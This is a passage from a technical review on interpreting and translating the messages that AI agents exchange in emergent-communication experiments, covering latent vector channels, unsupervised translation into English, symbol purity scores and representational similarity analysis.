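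Before translating such a vector, it is worth checking that its content matters to the receiver. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this by replacing the sender's message with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem. With one small language model on a set of mathematics problems, messages raised accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with no message. A message from a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so only the other 6.67 depended on having the right message. On easier arithmetic problems, messages lowered accuracy by 1 point overall, because receiving any message lowered it by 6.17 points and having the right one raised it by 5.17. A translation of what a message conveys about its problem could explain only the gain from having the right message.

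Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, found a stronger dependence on content. They gave two agents one fact each, with both facts needed to answer a science question with eight options, and trained a channel that carries four vectors of 128 numbers. The receiver answered 80.8 per cent of questions correctly with the right message, 72.6 per cent with no message and 46.8 per cent with a message from another question. In a simpler task, when they changed the sender's fact but not the receiver's input, the receiver switched to the answer the new fact required in 72.9 per cent of cases. These results show that the vectors convey facts, but the experiment did not translate any of the vectors into words, and Gazzaev and colleagues do not claim that people could read them.

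*Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (Seddik and Fard, 2026) uses a KL divergence like the one in q, but uses it to fit vectors to text, whereas a translator has to fit text to vectors it can't change. In the paper's system, one language model plans a solution, a second revises the plan and a third writes the answer. Training adjusts the link that produces the sender's vectors so that the receiving model's predictions after those vectors are closer to its predictions after the sender's text.

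The predictions that Seddik and Fard compare are also about the receiver's own output rather than what the sender observed, so their measure is closer to the pragmatic criterion than to the semantic one. Accuracy with several agents was 3.5 points higher, averaged over all versions of their method, than with training on the final answer alone. That average includes three other training terms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of matching predictions.

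The same kind of measure can also test a translation directly, as work on soft prompts shows. A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that researchers train and place in a model's input to improve its performance on a task. Nobody sends it as a message, but the model reads it as it would read one. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a soft prompt that makes a student model behave more like a better-trained teacher on mathematics, mainly by getting it to check intermediate results. The measure is

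G = 100 × ( 1 − KL(teacher ‖ student with the added input) / KL(teacher ‖ student alone) )

so 100 means that the student predicts exactly what the teacher does, and 0 means that the added input makes no difference. The soft prompt reduced the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, a G of 86.8 per cent. Written instructions to the same effect, in the same position, reached at most 2.1 per cent. "Check your work" is a fair summary of what the vectors make the model do, yet as a replacement for them it is almost useless. This does not show that no English text would work, because the researchers tried only a few instructions.

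Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, instead trained a model to write the English version. Used alone as prompts, its descriptions kept 32 per cent of the soft prompts' performance on average. The two results are not directly comparable because they use different measures and tasks, but in both, the English lost most of the vectors' effect.

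Free-text decoding has gone furthest with the vectors inside a single model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need no inventory of candidates, because their method scores a description by how well a second network can rebuild the vector from it. They first train both networks on summaries of the text that came before each vector, after which the descriptions account for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the variation between vectors. Further training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent. The initial training and a penalty for drifting away from the summaries keep the descriptions in readable English, which the score itself does not require.

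To test whether a description captured something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a vector from a model that was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and pushed the model's internal state in the direction of the difference. When the push was strong enough, it changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

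The descriptions tend to get the theme right but details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Under belief matching, a wrong name is worse than a vaguer description such as "a ruler of this dynasty", even if both rebuild the vector equally well.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) comes closer to the belief test of 2017 because it measures what a reader can learn from the descriptions. The reader is Qwen3-8B, the language model that also supplied the vectors. In one task, it has to identify which of nine native languages the writers of English essays speak. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the questions, it identified such attributes more accurately from descriptions of four to eight vectors than from the text itself. The researchers knew the correct answers independently, so a convincing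 but false description would have lowered the score. As with the colours and birds, however, the reader was a model, and people might draw different conclusions from the same words.

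## Machine translation of agent messages into English sentences

A machine translation system builds its output word by word, so it does not need the fixed list of phrases that belief matching chooses from. Researchers have trained such systems on agents' messages both with and without examples of correct translations. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) paired each message with an English caption of the photograph the sender had observed. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues gave their system one collection of messages and one of captions, without indicating which belonged together.

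### Learning from pairs

Yao and colleagues ran the trained sender on 50,000 captioned photographs that the agents had not seen in training. They paired each message with its photograph's caption and trained a translation network on the pairs, much as one would train a French–English system. They wanted to measure how close a protocol comes to human language, not to read individual messages, so they stopped training after two passes through the data to favor protocols that resemble English. They scored each translation by how many words it shared, in the same order, with the human caption.

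Training on pairs applies the co-occurrence criterion to whole sentences and has the same weakness. If the sender signals brightness and most bright scenes in the collection are beaches, the network will translate the message into a sentence about beaches.

### Learning from two separate collections

Pairs are available only if someone has described the very situations in which the agents exchanged messages. Levy and colleagues did without them, using these steps:

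1. Train a sender and a receiver on a referential game with photographs from MSCOCO, a collection of about 118,000 everyday scenes with five human captions each. Every message consists of six symbols from a set of 64, followed by an end marker. Record the messages.
2. Take a language model that has already learned from a large amount of English text.
3. Continue its training on the messages and the captions, so that a single network represents both symbols and English words.
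4. Damage sentences by dropping, blanking or moving some of the words, and train the model to restore them. It does this in both languages and learns what a normal caption and a normal message look like. This step is called denoising.
5. Have the model translate a real caption into a message, however badly, and train it to recover the caption from that message. Do the same starting from real messages. This is back-translation, and it runs alongside denoising.

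Back-translation works without paired messages and sentences because the original sentence serves as the correct answer. But nothing in the process links a message to a photograph. A system that translated the zebra message as "elephant", and "elephant" as the zebra message, would still recover every sentence. Only statistical differences in how often zebras and elephants appear, and in what surroundings, make the system less likely to learn this swap.

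The statistics were unusually helpful because the captions described the same collection of photographs as the messages. Trains appear in roughly the same share of the captions as of the photographs, and in roughly the same share of the messages if the sender marks trains at all. Someone deciphering an unknown protocol would rarely have an English text that matched its subject so closely.

### How good the translations were

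The game had four versions, which differed in how the program chose the nine distractors:

- Random: any photographs from the collection.
- Inter-category: photographs from nine different categories, none of them the target's.
- Supercategory: photographs from the target's broad group, such as a cow when the target is a giraffe.
- Category: photographs from the target's own category, such as other giraffes.

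Levy and colleagues compared each translation with the five human captions and kept the best match. BLEU, their main score, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many short word sequences the translation shares with the caption. The CLIP score compares the translation with the photograph, using a network that other researchers trained to match pictures with text.

| Source of the text | Receiver finds target among 10 | Message entropy | BLEU | CLIP score |
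|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random game | 80.2% | 7.8 | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Inter-category game | 78.4% | 7.7 | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Supercategory game | 77.4% | 9.3 | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Category game | 70.5% | 6.8 | 7.41 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |
| Chinese captions | – | – | 5.65 | – |
| Real English captions | – | – | – | 0.29 |

Messages from trained agents clearly translate better than messages from untrained ones, but the translations are still far from human captions. The best CLIP score is a bit under a third of the way from the untrained agents' score to that of human captions.

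Messages from the Inter-category game translated best, and those from the Supercategory game, which were the most varied, translated worst. Levy and colleagues had expected harder games to produce more detailed messages that would be easier to translate. They suggest that distractors from other categories push the agents to signal the target's category, which captions also tend to name.

The Category game is harder to explain this way. All ten candidates share the target's category, so naming it doesn't help identify the target, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on cues such as camera angle, background and object size. But the published translations from this game mention sheep, trains and skateboards, and its BLEU score is higher than the Random game's. Captions probably contain little about camera angle, so a system trained to write them would translate a message about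 angle into whatever objects are common at that angle, just as the bird translator could only produce phrases from its list.

The comparison with Chinese also makes the agents' scores look better than they are. Levy and colleagues ran the same method on about 30,000 Chinese captions to see what scores a real language would get. The agents' messages scored higher, but there were more of them, and fewer than 7 per cent of the test messages in any game were absent from the training data. The system could therefore succeed by memorising whole messages, without working out what any symbol contributes. The Chinese output also shows how wrong translations can be at this level of BLEU. A caption about two zebras strolling across grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field."

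Levy and colleagues repeated the experiment with agents that started from different random seeds, and compared how well each system translated the messages for the same photographs. For the Inter-category game, the correlation between seeds was close to zero. They conclude that each pair of agents develops its own protocol. This is likely, but such a low correlation is still surprising. Some photographs, such as a tennis player on a court, have stock captions that should be easy to match under any protocol, which should make the scores correlate somewhat. Scores for single short sentences are noisy, which may be part of the reason. The result does not show that the agents' categories differed, because two protocols could group photographs identically while their translators made different mistakes.

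### Invented details

One published translation ends with "and a mouse", although the photograph shows no mouse. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the training captions all being of similar length, which leads the system to keep writing after it has translated everything in the message.

A translation system can also invent details when it doesn't need to fill space. Suppose a sender uses one message for 100 photographs of desks. People caption 40 of them "a laptop and a mouse", 35 "a laptop and a lamp" and 25 "a laptop". The most likely caption given the message is "a laptop and a mouse", which is false for 60 of the photographs. "A laptop" is true of all 100, but a system that picks the most likely caption will not choose it.

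Levy and colleagues took the examples in their appendix from the thousand translations with the highest BLEU scores, and even these contain many such errors. A red and white double-decker bus became a blue and white bus, a dog on a bed became a child, and a woman with a tennis racket became a man. The theme is usually right. The message about the bus probably conveyed something like "bus in a street", and the colours probably came from the system's knowledge of captions.

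The entropies in the table support this reading because they limit how much information a message can convey. They must be in bits, since natural logarithms could not give a value of 14.3 for a collection of this size. The Inter-category game's 7.7 bits correspond to about 210 equally common messages, enough on average to answer about eight yes-or-no questions about a photograph. The Category game's entropy corresponds to only about 110 messages. A ten-word caption that gives the number of people, their sex, their clothes, what they are doing and where usually contains more information than that, and the excess has to come from the English side.

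### The missing control

Many captions begin with a phrase like "a man riding a", so a fluent sentence unrelated to the message may still overlap with a human caption and score some BLEU points. Measuring how many requires comparing the translations with equally fluent sentences that do not depend on the message.

The untrained agents' BLEU score of 0.07 shows that the system needs regular messages to work, but not what a normal caption of the wrong photograph would score. Levy and colleagues report that none of the word sequences in the translations of these agents' messages appeared in the training text, so the system was not writing normal captions for them.

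A shuffling test would show this with little extra work. It would score each translation against the captions of a different, randomly chosen photograph and subtract the result from the real score. A stricter version would choose the other photograph from the same category, to test whether the translation contains anything beyond the theme. Levy and colleagues report neither test. Similar controls were already in use. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) compared agents' messages with shuffled and random ones, and Yao and colleagues shuffled the symbols within each message.

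The BLEU score of 9.21 is probably higher than a shuffled control would get. In a separate test, Levy and colleagues used photographs that each showed a single kind of object, and sorted them into twelve broad groups. For 67 per cent of the messages, more than half of the photographs came from one group, and for 23 per cent, more than nine tenths did. (A later section covers adjusted mutual information, which measures such agreement with a correction for chance.) Many messages therefore have a theme that a translation could get right, but it is unknown how much of the 9.21 comes from these themes.

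### The round trip through the receiver

Levy and colleagues propose another test as future work, which uses the original receiver as the judge:

1. Translate the sender's message into English.
2. Translate the English back into a message.
3. Give this message to the receiver along with the ten candidate photographs.
4. Compare its success with its success on the original message.

If the receiver found the target 78 per cent of the time with the original messages and 75 per cent after the round trip, the English sentence would have preserved nearly all the information the receiver uses, whereas a fall to 10 per cent would mean that all of it had been lost. Unlike BLEU, this test doesn't penalise a translation for leaving out details that a captioner happened to mention. It also measures how much of the information the receiver uses is preserved, rather than how similar two strings of symbols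 are.

Levy and colleagues also report how well their system translates captions into messages. The BLEU scores are much higher in this direction than from messages to captions, ranging from 14.55 for the Supercategory game to 39.31 for the Category game. But many Category game messages consist mostly of one repeated symbol, so a guess can match much of a message. The scores also don't measure whether the receiver would pick the right photograph.

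Translating a message into English and back would miss some serious errors. If the English swapped zebras and elephants, the return translation would swap them back. An invented mouse would also go undetected if the return translation ignored it. The test detects when the English omits information, but not when it adds false information. Detecting false information requires a reader who is independent of the system that wrote the English, such as a person who chooses among the photographs after reading the sentence.

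The choice of distractors also matters. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that uniformly drawn distractors lead to coarse messages. For the same reason, a round-trip test with random distractors would be easy to pass. "A bus" is enough to find the target if no other candidate shows a bus. A more demanding test would use nine distractors that also show buses.

*EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) turns messages into pictures instead of sentences. Its agents play a game with MSCOCO photographs and 128 candidates, using messages of eight symbols from a set of 256. An image generator then produces a picture from a message. Avoiding English vocabulary should help with properties that captions rarely mention. But invented details are likely to be at least as much of a problem as they are in sentences, because a picture of a bus has to show its colour, which a sentence can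 leave out.

### When statistics determine a translation

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, work out conditions under which a translator can succeed without pairs. Their main example is the communication of sperm whales. They define the correct translation as the one that an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both whale and English, would give. The learner has a set Θ of possible translators and a prior ρ, which gives the plausibility of each English text as a translation. It chooses the translator f whose outputs are most plausible overall:

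choose the f in Θ with the highest Σ log ρ( f(x) )

where the sum runs over the observed texts x. The theory assumes that Θ contains the correct translator, that the prior never gives a correct translation a probability of zero, and that no translator gives two texts the same translation.

Whether this finds the correct translator depends on how much the two languages have in common and how rich they are. In one of their models, every sentence states that one kind of animal eats another. Take the Welsh sentences "bwytaodd siarc siarc" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and a set of English sentences that includes "sharks eat sharks" and "sharks eat salmon". The only English noun that occurs twice in a sentence is "sharks", so "siarc" must be "shark", and then "eog" is probably "salmon". The error of the chosen translator is at most of the order of

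log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √( r log n / m )

where n is the number of English nouns, r the number of nouns in the unknown language, d the average number of facts per noun, α the agreement between the two languages about the facts, and m the number of sentences observed. More sentences reduce only the second term. If each noun takes part in few facts, several dictionaries fit equally well and no amount of data can separate them. Rich languages are therefore easier to translate, which Goldwasser and colleagues also found in simulations with ten nouns.

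Their other model assumes no structure in the language, only that a share α of all texts is nonsense in both. The error is then of the order of

log |Θ| / ( α × min(m, |T|) )

where |T| is the number of texts in the unknown language and |Θ| the number of possible translators. This is discouraging for the agents' messages if they have no internal structure. Suppose each message is an indivisible code and could mean either of two sentences. There are then 2 to the power |T| possible translators, so log |Θ| equals |T|, and the bound is at least 1/α. Since α is at most one half in this model, the bound is at least 2, which rules out no error rate at all. The theory offers assurance only if translators reuse parts, so that learning a symbol in one message helps with others.

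Levy and colleagues' system could match frequent messages with frequent captions, an advantage that both of these models leave out because they treat all texts as equally common. But a six-symbol message about a single photograph lacks the consistency checks that a long text provides. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a translator that renders "reef" as "ocean basin", a mistake that becomes noticeable once the next paragraph mentions sea turtles, which don't live that deep.

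The theory also explains why fluent output is poor evidence of a correct translation. The learner maximises plausibility, so we should expect plausible English whether or not the translation is right. If translators may give different texts the same translation and the penalty for losing information is weak enough, the best solution is to translate everything as the single most plausible text. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a translator that outputs "Hello" whatever the input. They also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

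### Resemblance without shared meaning

A protocol can share the statistics of a human language without sharing any of its meanings. Yao and colleagues trained a language model on agents' messages and then on a small amount of text in each of ten human languages. Training on the messages first reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by 24.6 per cent on average. Training first on strings of balanced brackets, which mean nothing, also helped, though usually by less. Most of the benefit remained when the symbols in each message were shuffled. For Romanian, perplexity was 265 without the extra training, 198 with the real messages and 211 with the shuffled ones.

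The translation score that Yao and colleagues computed from pairs predicted this benefit better than success in the game did. For Hebrew, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.74. This suggests that the score reflects statistical structure, but it is weak evidence that the score measures shared meaning, because brackets provide the same kind of benefit. Captioning photographs is a better test, because the model has to connect symbols with what a picture shows. Training on messages raised the caption score from 60.9 to 62.5, while training on shuffled messages lowered it to 59.2.

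Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, optimised directly for resemblance to human language. They tried more than a thousand combinations of settings for a signalling game and kept those whose messages worked best as practice text on XferBench, a benchmark that also uses ten human languages. The best protocols could use about 10,000 symbols but used only around 1,000. They outscored every earlier protocol tested and a corpus of Hindi, although the Hindi text was an outlier with unusually low entropy.

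The XferBench score does not depend on what the symbols stand for. The benchmark discards what the model has learned about individual symbols before the model moves on to human text, so swapping the labels of any two symbols throughout would make no systematic difference to the score. The sender in Boldt and Mortensen's game also receives only a list of numbers, not anything with an English name. In the best run, the list had eleven entries with six possible values each. Conversely, a protocol with twenty symbols, one for each of twenty animals, would be trivial to translate but would probably do badly on XferBench, because it has so few words and no sentences.

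## Which photographs set off each symbol

The photographs a sender uses a symbol for can suggest what the symbol means. If the sender used symbol 17 for photographs of cows, dogs and sheep, "animal" is a reasonable first translation. Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted the symbols in their photograph game this way, and also measured how closely the resulting groups matched human categories.

### Purity, its chance level and its ceiling

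Their 463 concepts fall into 20 broad categories, such as mammal, weapon and vehicle, which McRae and colleagues had drawn up in 2005. For each concept they took 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and found the symbol that the sender used most often when the concept was the target. Concepts with the same symbol formed a group. Purity is the share of concepts that belong to the most common category within their group:

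purity = (1/N) × Σ max n(s, c)

where N is the number of concepts, n(s, c) is the number of concepts with symbol s in category c, the maximum is over categories, and the sum is over symbols.

Suppose there are 20 concepts and two symbols. Symbol 1 goes with six mammals, two birds and two fruits, and symbol 2 with five vehicles and five tools. The largest category has six members in the first group and five in the second, so the purity is (6 + 5)/20, or 55 per cent.

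Purity tends to rise with the number of symbols, and a sender with a separate symbol for every concept would score 100 per cent. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore compared each score with a chance level, which they got by shuffling the symbols among the concepts.

Purity also has a ceiling, because each symbol can contribute only one category to the total. With two symbols, it cannot exceed the combined share of the two largest categories. In the example, these are the mammals and either the vehicles or the tools, which together make up 55 per cent. The sender reaches this ceiling by perfectly separating living from non-living things, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a symbol's category is strange. A sender that put the mammals with the tools, and the vehicles with the birds and fruits, would also score 55 per cent, so with this few symbols even the highest possible score does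 not necessarily mean that the category is familiar.

### What the two senders did

Lazaridou and colleagues represented each photograph as a list of numbers, either VGG's class scores or the output of the layer before, and tried two sender designs. The informed sender compares the two photographs' lists number by number, while the agnostic sender gets the lists joined together and has to learn which numbers correspond.

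| Sender | Picture input | Symbols used | Purity | Published margin over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| informed | class scores | 58 of 100 | 46% | 27 points |
| informed | layer before | 38 of 100 | 41% | 23 points |
| informed | class scores | 10 of 10 | 35% | 18 points |
| informed | layer before | 10 of 10 | 32% | 17 points |
| agnostic | either | 2 of 10 or 100 | 19–21% | 15 points |

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether the informed sender's many symbols were synonyms. They tabulated how often the sender used each symbol for each pair in a sample of photograph pairs, and estimated that the table contained about 50 independent patterns, so most of the symbols had a use of their own.

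The published margins for the agnostic sender cannot be right if each concept belongs to one category. With two symbols, purity is never below the share of the largest category, because labelling both groups with that category would get that share right. The ceiling also limits purity to twice that share, so purity can be at most twice its chance level. But a purity of 21 per cent and a margin of 15 points imply a chance level of 6 per cent, which would limit purity to 12 per cent.

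The column most likely contains the chance levels themselves. Chance would then be 15 per cent for two symbols, 17 or 18 for ten, 23 for 38 and 27 for 58. These figures agree with those from a second game (described below), where subtracting the margins from the purities gives chance levels of 16 per cent for two or three symbols, 18 for ten and 24 for 43. If so, the informed sender's 46 per cent is 19 points above chance instead of 27, and the agnostic sender's margin is only 4 to 6 points. This is consistent with Lazaridou and colleagues' report that all the scores differ significantly from chance.

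With two symbols, a chance level of 15 per cent also means that no category holds more than 15 per cent of the concepts, so the ceiling is at most 30 per cent. The agnostic sender's score of about 20 per cent is therefore better than it looks, because it is at least a third of the way from chance to the ceiling.

Lazaridou and colleagues saw a rough division between living and non-living things in the agnostic sender's two groups. This intrigued them because some psychologists regard it as the most basic distinction in human concepts. The division is probably real, but "living" and "non-living" cannot be full translations of the two symbols, because the agents won far more often than two fixed categories would allow.

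The sender might instead compare the two photographs and use symbol 1 when the target is more animal-like than the distractor. Cows would then usually get symbol 1 and guns symbol 2, so grouping concepts by their most frequent symbol would produce the same division. "The more animal-like of the two" would be a better translation of symbol 1, but readers could not tell this from the groups alone.

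### Different photographs of the same concept

In the second version of the game, the sender and the receiver get different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target is a dog, for example, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Lazaridou and colleagues wanted to stop the agents from relying on details of one picture. The brightness of the sender's photograph is little help to a receiver looking at a different one.

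The agents still won between 92 and 100 per cent of games. The table compares the four settings that both versions share. The last column assumes that the first game's published margins are really chance levels.

| Sender and vocabulary | Purity, same → different photographs | Margin as published | Margin as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| informed, 100 symbols | 41 → 45% | 23 → 21 | 18 → 21 |
| informed, 10 symbols | 32 → 37% | 17 → 19 | 15 → 19 |
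| agnostic, 100 symbols | 19 → 23% | 15 → 7 | 4 → 7 |
| agnostic, 10 symbols | 21 → 28% | 15 → 12 | 6 → 12 |

Purity rose by 4 to 7 points, which Lazaridou and colleagues call a small increase. In the published figures, its margin over chance fell in three of the four settings, which would make the rise unconvincing. With the correction, the margin rose in all four, by 3 to 6 points. The correction therefore weakens the first game's results but supports the claim that using different photographs brings symbols closer to human categories.

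As further evidence, one agnostic sender won 92 per cent of these games with two symbols. It must therefore still have been comparing the target with the distractor, but on some property that different photographs of a concept share. That property could be how animal-like the object is, or the usual background, since most photographs of dolphins show water.

This version of the game also brings human concepts into training, because someone has to label the photographs before the program can choose two different dogs. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) consider this a severe limit on the method. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, they instead give the two agents differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of one picture.

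The labels don't fully explain the rise in purity, though. They reward a sender for treating two dogs alike, but not for treating a dog and a cow alike, and purity here measures the broader grouping.

### Messages of several symbols

With longer messages, the analyst can collect photographs for a whole message or for part of one. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) trained agents on MSCOCO photographs, again processed by VGG, with a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols. The receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors. The sender did not see the distractors, so its messages could not depend on a comparison with them. This makes the messages easier to interpret than those of Lazaridou and colleagues' agents.

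Havrylov and Titov inspected a small number of messages from agents limited to five symbols:

1. They took a random photograph of an animal and generated the sender's message for it.
2. They went through the collection and randomly selected photographs whose messages began with the same symbol.
3. They did the same for photographs that shared the first two symbols, and then the first three.
4. They repeated the procedure with a photograph of food.

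Photographs whose messages began with 5747 showed animals, and those whose messages began with 5747 5747 7125 showed a particular type of bear. When 5747 came third, the photographs had no obvious category in common. Havrylov and Titov conclude that the order of symbols matters and that the agents use a kind of hierarchical code, in which each further symbol narrows the class. They saw a similar pattern with photographs of food.

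Part of this pattern is automatic, because every message that begins with 5747 5747 7125 also begins with 5747. The photographs with the longer prefix must therefore be a subset of those with the shorter one. This doesn't explain why the smaller set also matches a human category. The bears are a good example, but Havrylov and Titov don't report how many prefixes behave this way or how many bear photographs have a different prefix.

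Two measurements by Havrylov and Titov suggest caution about reading a symbol as a word. They removed the symbols of a message one at a time and recorded the largest resulting fall in the probability that the receiver gave to the target. The fall was 0.193 for the agents' messages and 0.287 for English captions, which a separate receiver had learned to read. It was smaller for the agents' messages even though they had further to fall, having led to the right photograph 96 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the captions. The information was evidently spread over several symbols, and Havrylov and Titov suggest that these were more like letters or syllables than words. If so, the photographs that set off a symbol may not reveal a meaning for it, just as photographs of things whose names contain "b" would not reveal a meaning for that letter.

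They also found that the sender had several ways to encode the same content, so photographs of bears might be spread over many messages, each with its own small set. Purity scores would not show this, because a category split between ten symbols can still score 100 per cent.

### How the groups depend on the agents' vision

*Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi, 2026) examines how the sets of photographs that set off each symbol change with the agents' vision networks. The agents have no target to find and get no reward. The two agents see different crops of the same MSCOCO photograph, and each produces a sequence of five symbols from a set of 100. The listener then estimates how well each sequence fits what it sees. It always adopts the speaker's sequence if that fits at least as well as its own, and sometimes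 adopts it even if it fits worse. It then trains on the sequence it has chosen.

Ochiai and colleagues call a sequence shared if both agents use it for the same photographs, at least ten of them, in a test set of 5,000. They paired a DINOv2 network with an identical one, with a smaller DINOv2, and with MAE, a network trained to restore hidden parts of pictures:

| Vision networks | Shared sequences | Photographs per sequence | Share containing the most common object | Spread measured by DINOv2 | Spread measured by MAE |
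|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | 78 | 33 | 94% | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| large and small DINOv2 | 47 | 47 | 98.5% | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2 and MAE | 11 | 548 | 83% | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The figures are averages over three runs. Spread is the average distance of a sequence's photographs from their centre, divided by the same average for the whole test set. A spread of 1 means the sequence's photographs are as varied as the test set.

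Agents with similar vision shared many fairly narrow groups. In the three groups that Ochiai and colleagues matched across conditions, replacing one DINOv2 model with a smaller one mostly changed the groups' boundaries rather than their themes. Agents with very different vision shared only a few broad groups, although the figure of 548 photographs varied enormously between runs. This fits the view that agents converge on the same categories largely because they are built alike.

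The 94 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because, unlike purity, it is not corrected for chance. People appear in roughly half of all MSCOCO photographs, so a group in which nearly every picture contains a person may not have much of a theme.

Spread requires no human categories, but it depends on which network measures the distances. The groups formed by identical agents are fairly compact under DINOv2 distances and much looser under MAE distances.

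### Examples, labels and rival descriptions

Published examples tend to make symbols look clearer than they are. Ochiai and colleagues show the photographs closest to the centre of each group, and Toquebiau and colleagues show the faces for which a symbol scored highest, such as older men for symbol 93. Both methods are sensible for illustrating typical use, but they leave out the borderline cases that would show where the category ends. Havrylov and Titov's random selection is more likely to include such cases. Even so, readers expect a row of photographs under one symbol to have something in common and will usually find something.

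A stricter method would be to write a description of the symbol from half of the photographs and use it to predict which of the rest get the symbol. This would also count the animal photographs for which the sender does not use the "animal" symbol, which are missing from a display of that symbol's photographs.

Counting category labels instead of looking at the photographs makes the result depend on which labels are used. Suppose a sender used one symbol for knives, stoves and apples. The symbol's purity would be low, because these are labelled as a weapon or tool, an appliance and a fruit, but an English speaker could easily group them as "things found in a kitchen". Low purity therefore shows only that a symbol fits McRae's 20 categories poorly, and it may still fit another human category.

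Toquebiau and colleagues had 40 human-labelled attributes for each face. They scored each symbol by how much more often the target had an attribute than the distractors in the same round, so the scores account for what the sender had to distinguish the target from. Symbol 57, for example, was associated with younger men with light facial hair. Their chart shows only 17 easily recognised attributes and omits others that are harder to judge, such as a pointy nose. They also acknowledge that symbols may depend on background colour, lighting or head direction, which had no labels.

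*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) introduces an algorithm that extracts rules from agents' messages, and notes that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret such messages. Automation reduces the temptation to pick flattering examples, but a program that relies on labels can find only labelled properties.

Several descriptions can also fit the same photographs. The pictures for 5747 may have animals in common, but many of them probably also have fur, grass or a single large shape against a plain background. If these properties usually occur together, the analyst needs pictures that separate them, such as a meadow without a cow or a cow in a kitchen, rather than more photographs of the same kind. The simplest description can be badly wrong. Dessì and colleagues recount that agents trained with the design of Lazaridou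 and colleagues could also communicate about images of pure noise, which contain no animals or vehicles.

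## What the agents respond to in a photograph

Looking at the photographs that share a symbol is not enough to tell which of their common properties triggers it. A sender that uses one symbol for photographs of dolphins may be responding to the animal, which would make "dolphin" the right translation, or to the water around it, which would make "blue" a better one.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, looked for the property of the photographs that the symbols referred to in the games of Lazaridou and colleagues. They retrained the agents 100 times on each version of the game, with different random starting weights, and counted a run as successful if the agents won at least 80 per cent of their validation games. They used the informed sender, which compares the two photographs directly, and a vocabulary of 100 symbols. Each agent received VGG's 4,096 numbers for a picture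 and converted them into its own representation. Bouchacourt and Baroni studied these representations rather than the symbols.

### Representational similarity analysis

The sender's numbers and the receiver's numbers have no common scale, so they can't be compared one by one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares them indirectly:

1. Take a collection of pictures and compute the sender's representation of each.
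2. For every pair of pictures, compute the cosine similarity of the two representations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
3. Do the same with the receiver's representations, or with VGG's output.
4. Rank the pairs from most to least similar in each set, and correlate the two rankings.

The result is 1 if both sets rank the pairs identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. An invented example with three pictures shows how two agents can agree with each other but not with their input:

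| Pair | Similarity in VGG's output | For the sender | For the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog A and dog B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| dog A and lorry | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| dog B and lorry | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both agents rank the pairs in the same order, so their RSA score with each other is 1. Each agent's score with VGG is −0.5.

### Agents that match each other but not their input

Bouchacourt and Baroni expected training to bring the agents closer to each other and to VGG. The game always pairs two different concepts, and VGG's output already separates concepts well, so the agents only had to preserve its similarities. But in the 96 successful runs of the same-picture game, sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other and only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs they scored 0.39 with each other, while the sender scored 0.58 with the input and the receiver 0.42.

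Pictures of the same concept became less similar to each other, from 1.94 standard deviations above the average similarity in VGG's output to only 0.57 above it in the sender's representations. The similarity between two avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. This is evidence against one harmless explanation, that the agents had stopped distinguishing between pictures of the same concept because the game never requires them to tell one dog from another. If they had, such pictures should have become more similar.

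The avocados and the telephone are among the most extreme cases, and the averages are less dramatic. A value of 0.57 means that two pictures of one concept were still more alike than most pairs, so training weakened the conceptual information but did not remove it. This similarity barely affects the 0.33, because only about 0.2 per cent of the pairs among the 4,610 test photographs show the same concept.

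The different-picture game, in which sender and receiver get different photographs of the same two concepts, was much harder to learn. Only 19 of the 100 runs succeeded, although Lazaridou and colleagues' agents had learned it well. The successful agents scored 0.90 with each other, and 0.40 and 0.37 with the input. The similarity of same-concept pictures fell less, to 1.07, and the similarity of pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, rose from 0.61 to 0.75. This fits the modest rise in purity that Lazaridou and colleagues found in this version, since purity also concerned broad categories.

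Bouchacourt and Baroni suggest that agents have to drift away from the input to communicate. The different-picture game gives little support for this, because the 81 failed runs ended about as far from the input (0.36 and 0.34) as the successful ones.

### Communicating about noise

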